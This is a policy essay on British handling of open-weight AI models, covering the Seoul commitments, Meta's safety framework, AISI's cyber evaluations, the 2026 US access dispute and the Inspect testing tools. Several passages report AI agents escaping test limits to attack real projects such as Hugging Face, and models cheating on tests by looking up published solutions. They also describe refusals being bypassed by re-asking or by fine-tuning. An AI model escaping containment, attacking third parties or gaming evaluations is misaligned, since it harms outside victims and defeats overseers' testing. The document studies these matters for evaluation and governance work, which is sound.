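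The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that experience has repeatedly shown that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and damage competition. They wanted openness to support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the market.

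It is hard to dispute the letter's points that a regulator is in a poor position if it relies on a company's own account of its model, and that independent researchers are a useful check. But British officials had written that open release had important benefits and that some models might be too risky for it. They had not claimed that proprietary control was the only way to prevent harm. The letter answers people who wanted a general restriction on open models better than it answers the guide of 27 October.

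The appeal to experience is also weaker than it looks, because it seems to draw largely on open-source software, where outsiders find a fault, somebody corrects the code and users install the correction. Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model too, but people who want to exploit a fault will keep the old version. The signatories did not discuss this. Roundtable 2's point about withdrawal is therefore the most serious objection to their case, although the delegates did not present it as a reply to Mozilla.

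Defenders of openness could respond that irreversibility only matters if a model is dangerous, and that somebody should have to show that it is. Mozilla (2024) made a related point in the United States a few months later, in a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology that urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also planned to challenge arguments for limits that rest on "unknown unknown" security risks. The main question is who should bear the burden of proof. Roundtable 8 put it on the vendor, which is easy to defend for a new and very capable model but would be excessive for the thousands of small ones that people publish every month. The letter's signatories also acknowledged having different views on how developers should release open models.

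### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea co-hosted, 16 companies committed to some of the practices on the Bletchley menu. The two governments published the terms as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and publish a safety framework explaining how it would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

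These commitments are voluntary. The companies choose their own thresholds, and nobody can fine them for ignoring those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

The signatories included Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, all of which published weights. They evidently did not think they had promised to stop doing so, since in the same press release Nick Clegg of Meta promoted the company's new open model, Llama 3, and the institute's chief executive said the institute was "committed to open source its large language models".

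The text never mentions open release, but the companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Because of the word "unreleased", a company can publish weights on purpose without breaking this promise, though it must guard them until then.

The promise about thresholds is more demanding. The text does not define "deploy", but publishing a model for anyone to run surely counts as deploying it. The companies also agreed to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. A company can foresee that somebody will fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so it cannot honestly rely on those refusals to keep the model below a threshold. On this reading, the same model could be acceptable behind an API but not as a download.

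The Seoul commitments define frontier AI much as the Bletchley papers do, so Mistral could publish a model somewhat less capable than the leading ones without the commitments applying to it. This is probably the largest gap in the Seoul text on open release.

The UK's own role is also small. Companies are to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments" as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for Meta and France for Mistral. Britain's AI institute can take part as an outside evaluator if a company invites it. The original 16 companies also did not include some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China.

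More companies signed the Seoul commitments than published a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted four more signatories after Seoul, bringing the total to 20, but only twelve companies with published policies. At least eight signatories therefore had none at the time of the count. Governments have not filled this gap. According to the UK government, countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later described the future of such standards as an open question because the summits had shifted their focus.

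### How Meta's framework treats open release

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta (2025) sorted models by risk and labelled critical risk "Stop development", high risk "Do not release", and moderate risk "Release". A model posed critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a biological attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without the model. Meta also wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly.

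Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this in April 2026. "Stop development" became "Develop with mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". This is partly a retreat, although the old version also included an instruction to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, which would have allowed its release. The new version is stricter in another respect, because a model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is a lower threshold than making one possible on its own. The passage that said Meta intended to keep releasing models openly no longer includes that statement, and Meta now describes the sharing of weights as subject to the framework's processes.

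The new framework is much more specific about what open release involves. When Meta tests a closed model's safeguards, it assumes attackers can only send requests and try jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who train the model further. Before publishing weights, its staff are to train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable someone else could make it. If Meta opens a model it first released as closed, it must update its published risk report. These rules follow the logic of the Seoul commitments well because they tie a model's risk to how Meta releases it.

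The safeguards Meta describes are mostly refusals trained into the model, together with filters, monitoring and identity checks around it. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of questions in a test related to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers attack it with jailbreaks. Meta says it may demand more where the form of release increases the risk. But even a perfect score would mean little for an open-weight model if an attacker could train the refusals away in an afternoon. If Meta applies its own test strictly, a high-risk model shouldn't qualify for open release until someone develops safeguards that survive retraining. Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the decision, and no British body has a say in it.

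Meta's releases in 2026 show how quickly a company's policy can change under such a framework. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of its new models, keeping some parts private and first checking that the models did not add new levels of risk. Meta then released the first, Muse Spark, as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* described as a significant loss for developers who had built on Meta's open ones. In August, Meta released a new open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). In an essay reported by Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful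 AI and that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones, arguments that a safety framework does not settle.

### Open weights in the International AI Safety Report

Bletchley also led governments to commission a regular scientific review of advanced AI, with Bengio as lead author. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, describes considerable benefits of open-weight models for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. The risks it identifies are much the same as those in the British papers of 2023. The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies, including on whether governments should restrict the publication of weights.

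## How the AI Security Institute tests models, and what open weights change

The Seoul commitments leave each developer to judge its own models, and AISI offers a separate assessment to those who want one. At Bletchley, 11 countries and several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

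### One test of a closed model, from access to publication

To start a test, the developer gives AISI access to a model through an API. Sometimes the model is not yet public, or has different safeguards from the version customers will get. Access to a version with different safeguards is useful because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request. AISI often cannot fine-tune a closed model, so it mostly has to test what the developer provides.

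AISI then chooses a type of harm to test for. Its main subjects are cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, models acting on their own or escaping control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, it looked at cyber-attacks and safeguards.

AISI uses two kinds of task to test models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of hacking, and the hardest suit a professional with at least ten years' experience. The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. At first AISI adapted public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that real networks have. *Cyber Range Design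 at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved to building its own networks, based on how it thinks AI could cause harm.

Models don't give the same answer every time, so AISI repeats each task, usually ten times, and averages the success rates across tasks. It also calculates a standard error, which measures how far that average might be off by chance. This is the standard deviation of the task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 70 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√70, or about five percentage points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

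AISI compares a model's results with those of human experts or earlier models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the hardest tasks and Anthropic's Mythos on 68.6%, Digital Today reported, which is too close to say which is better. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how one program functioned without seeing its source code, a task that AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours. It was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

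People with doctorates scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model can beat this human baseline and still get many answers wrong.

AISI also tells developers what it finds. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI's testing had revealed "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, but he didn't give a figure. AISI reports that finding a jailbreak for biological questions took 10 minutes of expert work in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests.

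Finally, AISI may publish some of the results. It keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name models or companies because AISI wanted to show general trends rather than rank developers. AISI did name GPT-5.5 a few months later.

### What AISI can do with a bad result

AISI has no power to stop a release, so if it finds something alarming, it can only try to persuade the developer, warn ministers or tell the public. A developer can also decline to give AISI the model.

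The government could probably put the most pressure on developers by embarrassing them publicly, but it has rarely done so. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. There is a reasonable case for this, since developers may share more in private, but it often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has passed a test, failed it or refused to take it.

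MPs have been asking harder questions. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Liam Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI should be easier for MPs to meet, because its influence depends on persuasion.

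Passing AISI's tests also doesn't prove that a model is safe. The institute says it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always build special tools for each model or give it as much computing power as possible. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the software around a model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model itself.

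### What changes when the weights are public

AISI can download published weights without anyone's permission, so it can test an open-weight model for as long as it likes, keep a copy, and rerun the same version years later when it has better tests. It still has to pay for the computing, but nobody can withdraw its access.

AISI can also do things with open models that a closed developer may not allow. In its research on political persuasion, it trained open models further to make them more persuasive. Some small models then rivalled larger and more expensive ones, and the extra training made more difference than size. This is hard to find out through an ordinary API. It is also worrying that anyone else who downloads an open model can train it in the same way.

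The disadvantage is that AISI's findings come too late to affect the release. The developer can still withdraw the download or publish a safer replacement, and AISI thinks both can help slow the spread of a harmful model. Otherwise the findings are most useful to potential victims, who can improve their defences, and to the developer when it decides what to do with its next model.

AISI can avoid this problem by testing an open-weight model before publication, but it then needs the developer's permission, as it does for a closed model. It can test the model without permission only after publication, when its best chance to prevent harm has passed.

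### Why audits should test the worst case

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends "full-access audits", in which testers can examine and alter the model as well as send it requests. The institute's safeguards researchers rated these audits and the careful choice of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, though they described their ratings as best guesses.

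It makes sense to test a closed model as the developer runs it, filters included, because that is the version people get. Users can alter an open-weight model, so a test of the original shows only the least that an attacker could do with it. To find out how much harm an attacker could do, testers have to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes themselves and then measure what it can do. AISI calls this a "crucial step" for open-weight releases.

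I think the reasoning is right, but "worst case" needs a limit. Somebody with enough money, data and skill could make almost any model dangerous, so a test with no limit would count against nearly every release. An auditor has to decide which attacker to plan for, because a fraudster with a rented computer can do much less than a foreign intelligence agency. The auditor also needs a baseline, which the government's 2023 comparison lacked. The obvious one is what the same attacker could make from models already public.

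An audit's findings may also become outdated after release. AISI's two-week experiment shows that better software can make an unchanged model more capable, so a model that passed an audit in January could do more by December.

### AISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

AISI tested open-weight models internally in 2025, but published little about how particular ones performed. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was quicker to discuss them by name. CAISI evaluated a Chinese open-weight model in November 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. AISI's public analysis followed in July 2026, when *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

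Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, using up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5. In a separate comparison, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*).

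AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company with about 20 computers. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's less capable Sonnet 4.5. AISI treated these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than narrow tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. On this evidence, the open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

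DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards did little to hinder AISI's testing. The model sometimes refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times, without needing to alter the weights.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same point every time, but they help a lot if the attack works occasionally.

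The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and CAISI published this joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Moonshot could in principle have changed its plans in response to the results, but nobody could force it to.

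Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

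Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*) and an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The hardest part was gaining the ability to run any code on the target by exploiting flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. Kimi K3 managed this on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models managed it on an average of 20.

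These tests could overstate the danger to a well-defended company. In "The Last Ones", nobody monitors the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. A real attacker who plans ten attempts may be caught on the second.

But they could also understate it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it thought probably led to a slight underestimate. It also doesn't report having fine-tuned them for hacking. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and came out before the weights were due. So none of these tests was the worst-case audit that AISI recommends. They are good evidence of what a criminal could do with the models straight after downloading them, but weaker evidence of what a skilled group could do after a month of work.

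These results also cover only hacking. AISI does not appear to have published similar results for a named open-weight model in chemistry or biology. This is a significant gap, though some of it may be deliberate. If AISI found that a model already on thousands of computers was good at helping people make a pathogen, publishing the result could show anyone who wanted to make one which model to use.

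### The 2026 dispute over access to American models

Access to closed models became much less certain in June 2026. The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even for the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The US lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

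Testers in other countries were also worried. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier notice from Washington of any similar restrictions in future (Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This seems inconsistent with the Commons committee's finding in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some models, though the FT and the committee may have meant different things by "major" or by access. The EU's cyber security agency had just received the older Mythos 5 but didn't get the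 new version either (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. But he said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

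On 25 September the dispute turned out to involve more than one model. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed American official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That claim is hard to check from outside. It fits with AISI's earlier access only if American testers had already finished their work each time.

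The American position has some logic. If a model can break into government computers, the US government will want to fix them before the model is shared any further. But Britain has the same need to protect its own computers, and a delay leaves British testers less time before the model's release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, The Indian Express reported. Gemini's inclusion did little to confirm the reversal, since the request had reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's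 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

Later work gives better evidence that access to American models continued. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, the model launched the attack in 83% of runs. The review shows that AISI and Anthropic cooperated closely, but on an older model.

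On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. OpenAI was evidently sharing powerful models with AISI again, or had never entirely stopped. It is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

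### Does the dispute strengthen the case for open weights?

Open weights make Britain's access to AI more secure in one way. The US government can ask Anthropic to withhold a model from the British government, but it cannot take back weights that AISI has already downloaded. British companies and public bodies that rely on downloaded models have the same protection. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and it would have been awkward to need a foreign company's permission during the attack. More broadly, Oxford researchers told Parliament that Britain cannot count on access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*).

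Open weights would also make some of AISI's work easier to check. Only people to whom Anthropic grants access can replay the Mythos 5 incident, but any competent laboratory with enough computing power could repeat a similar experiment on an open-weight model.

But I don't think the dispute is a strong argument for publishing the most capable models. AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and no amount of testing on GLM-5.2 can show what Mythos 5.1 can do. Open weights would have solved the problem only if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5.1. Every criminal and foreign intelligence service would then have had access too, and AISI would have got the model too late to recommend changes before release. A private arrangement is a much more proportionate solution. In the summer, G7 countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI, according to Chatham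 House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Open weights don't end Britain's dependence on other countries either. The three models AISI named in its July tests all came from China. Britain can keep the copies it has, but a Chinese company can stop publishing new models, or Beijing can tell it to stop, and the old copies will gradually fall behind. The dispute is therefore a good reason for Britain to keep and learn to use existing open-weight models, but a weaker reason to want developers to release more powerful ones.

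A British law requiring developers to give AISI access would help when a company is reluctant, but it might not have helped much in September. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it not to, the company would have had to choose between them, and it could have decided not to offer the model in Britain.

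## Inspect and the evaluation tools the UK released as open source

Anyone can use most of AISI's testing software, although AISI needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. The main piece is Inspect, a free Python library for testing large language models. AISI built it for its own evaluations and released it to the public in May 2024.

### How Inspect runs a test

A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's official guide, *Inspect*, explains them with an example that tests whether a model can keep track of what people know.

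The dataset is a table of questions with correct answers, or with notes on how to mark them. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must work out where she will look for it. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply, but the one in the guide also asks the model to reason step by step, then criticise its own answer. Other solvers give the model tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through a long task. The scorer marks the result. It can check a one-word answer by comparing the text, but usually needs a second model to mark a longer one.

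Inspect saves a log of each test. If a model fails every task, a tester can read the log to find out whether the tasks were too hard or a tool was broken. To test another model, the tester changes one setting. Inspect can send the questions to a closed model through its API or run an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware.

Some tests let the model run code, which could damage the tester's computers or reach other people's. Inspect can run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute says testers should decide which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host computer and what the model may reach over a network. For the riskiest tests, the toolkit offers virtual machines, which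 behave like separate computers.

None of this guarantees containment. AISI acknowledged that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and in March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out. Four months later, isolation failed in an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

### What a score of 62% shows

Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 62%. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the standard error depends only on the score and the number of questions:

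√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here gives roughly 55% to 69%. This is a reasonable range for how the model would do on a much larger set of similar questions. Testers need more questions to narrow the range, and 800 to halve the standard error.

Asking the same 200 questions again is less helpful because it shows how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how the model would handle new questions. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, suggest asking 100 questions ten times each to measure this variation. Testers can stop repeating the questions once the variation between runs is small compared with the variation between questions.

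Suppose a second model gets 132 questions right, or 66%. If we treat the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the four-point lead is about 4.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so it is better to compare them question by question. If they differed on only 12 questions, and the second model was right on ten of those, the standard error of its lead falls to 1.7 points, and luck is a much less likely explanation. Readers of a league table that gives only the two averages can't tell which of these situations applies.

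The 62% score also doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether the model had already seen them in training. It needs a baseline too, since 62% would easily beat the people with doctorates who answered the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions but would be a very poor score on a primary school arithmetic test. And a model that answers written questions about viruses well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and described a plan to use quick tests to decide which models experts should study more closely.

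### Releases and users since 2024

Sunak's government announced the release of Inspect on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first time a state-backed body had led development of such a platform and released it for wider use. Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software. AISI has since added several other tools.

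| Date | Release | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Inspect | Software for writing, running and scoring tests |
| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | A shared library of ready-made tests |
| August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Isolated environments for code that models run |
| By December 2025 | Inspect Cyber and ControlArena | Tools for building hacking tests and for experiments on controlling AI |
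| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | A guide to the computing, security and record-keeping that large tests need |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that separate organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, with little outside review. The library grew from more than 70 tests in July 2025 to more than 200 in June 2026. AISI gives a figure of over 1,000 in its list of extensions, presumably because it counts the tests differently there.

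The inspect-evals library has become less open to outside contributors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the release page for the November version, the non-profit Generality Labs now maintains the library and accepts code only from people it has approved. Anyone can still use the tests, report a fault or add a listing for a test they keep elsewhere.

Inspect changes quickly. It had reached version 0.3.271 by 26 September 2026 and was still labelled "beta", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Frequent updates help fix faults, but researchers who want to repeat an old result need to know which version produced it.

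The best evidence of Inspect's usefulness comes from organisations that could have built their own software. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI also helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes. By November 2024 other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, which doesn't name them. Anthropic and Hugging Face have built extensions for it.

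More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, up from just over 50 in November 2024. These figures don't measure use, since most users never contribute and some contributors may have made only one small correction. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, called its tools the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world but gave no usage figures. The claim is plausible, partly because few other governments have released anything similar.

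### Why AISI gave the software away

In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) explained that AISI chose open source to build trust and encourage people to take part. Outsiders could check and improve the institute's methods. Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI in 2024, hoped Inspect would give governments, companies and universities a shared way to test models.

Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open technology body OpenUK, gave more practical reasons in BetaNews' *A practical solution to the AI challenge*. She said companies could inspect the code and connect it to their own systems. AISI could not test every model, so other organisations could use Inspect to test their own. She also thought Britain, which develops few models, might end up setting the world's standard for testing them.

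Saving work is the most convincing of these reasons. Apollo Research said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. The argument about trust is sound but limited, because outsiders can only check the parts they can see. They can confirm that Inspect adds up a score correctly, but not that AISI's private questions are sensible.

### The tests AISI keeps private

Publishing Inspect does not reveal what the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) asks the models. In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explained that AISI kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. Its early tests in chemistry and biology used more than 600 private questions written by experts, according to a copy of the institute's results on Longterm Wiki.

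In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute explains more fully what to withhold. Some datasets contain detailed answers about making weapons or attacking computers. Attackers could use records of successful jailbreaks as instructions. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which is a reason to withhold even harmless ones. The institute recommends telling the public how evaluators made and checked a dataset, while giving developers the details they need to fix a fault.

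When AISI tests a closed model, its questions usually have to pass through the developer's computers, so it wants guarantees that companies will not log them. It doesn't need such a guarantee when it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

If AISI reports that a model did well on private biology questions, an independent scientist can't repeat the test and has to trust the institute. Sharing the questions with another government's institute would allow a second opinion, but the public would still have to rely on officials.

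### Leaks into training data

The main objection to publishing tests is that they can easily end up in models' training data, so models may learn the answers. Part of a model's score might then come from memory. Models with internet access can also cheat during the test. NIST reports that CAISI caught some looking up published solutions to hacking puzzles. A sandbox without internet access prevents this, but it cannot remove what a model has already learned.

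One of evaluators' two main defences is to put a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters, in the test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. Adding the string takes little effort, but filtering works only if developers search for it.

Keeping some of the questions private is safer. Suppose evaluators split 400 questions at random into two halves and publish one. A later model scores 62% on the public half and 50% on the private half. The standard error of this 12-point gap is about 4.9 points, so the gap is probably due to leakage rather than chance. The private score is also the better estimate of what the model can do.

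Developers can partly get around this by using the public questions to generate similar ones for training. The Canadian institute therefore thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test, though they still disagree about how large.

The objection is a good reason not to judge a new model's safety on public tests alone. It is a much weaker reason to keep Inspect private, because the software contains no secret answers. It is also a weak reason to withhold Inspect Evals, since many of its tests were already public and the library mainly makes them easier to run. AISI's policy of sharing the software and keeping its most sensitive questions private seems about right.

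### Why shared tools do not guarantee comparable results

Two laboratories can run the same Inspect test on the same model and get different scores if one writes better instructions, provides more tools or lets the model work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use changes how capable it appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

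Giving every model identical instructions does not fully solve this, because the wording may suit one model better than another. Abbas and colleagues still avoided special prompting in their comparisons for consistency. This is sensible for ranking models under fixed conditions, but it can underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of them.

Copying a test accurately is also difficult. The maintainers of Inspect Evals expect a new version of a test to come within 5% of the published result. Larger differences are fairly common because researchers often leave out details such as the model's exact settings. To save money, contributors sometimes run only 10–20% of the questions. In the example above, 20% would be 40 questions, with a standard error of about 7.7 points, so a correct copy could easily fail the check and a faulty one could pass.

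A shared library can also spread mistakes. If everybody uses the same faulty scorer, their results will agree but be wrong, whereas two independently written scorers might disagree and reveal the fault. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also worry that everyone might neglect whatever the popular tests don't measure.

Inspect's logs make many differences between evaluations easier to find. For example, a second laboratory can use them to check whether a model failed the task or ran out of time. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers model settings and scoring criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared software and guidance should make results more comparable, provided that laboratories publish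 their settings.

### Why releasing Inspect is not a policy on model weights

Inspect contains no AI model, so people who download it need to supply their own. A government could publish Inspect and ban the release of powerful open-weight models without contradicting itself. Brock made much the same distinction in May 2024, when she described Inspect's release as "traditional open sourcing of software" that had nothing to do with making AI itself open.

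That month, Hogarth credited GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, whose developers had published their weights and training data, with inspiring AISI to release Inspect. He clearly admired some open models, but these three were far less capable than the leading models of the day, and we can't infer from his remarks whether he thought a company should publish the weights of a dangerous model.

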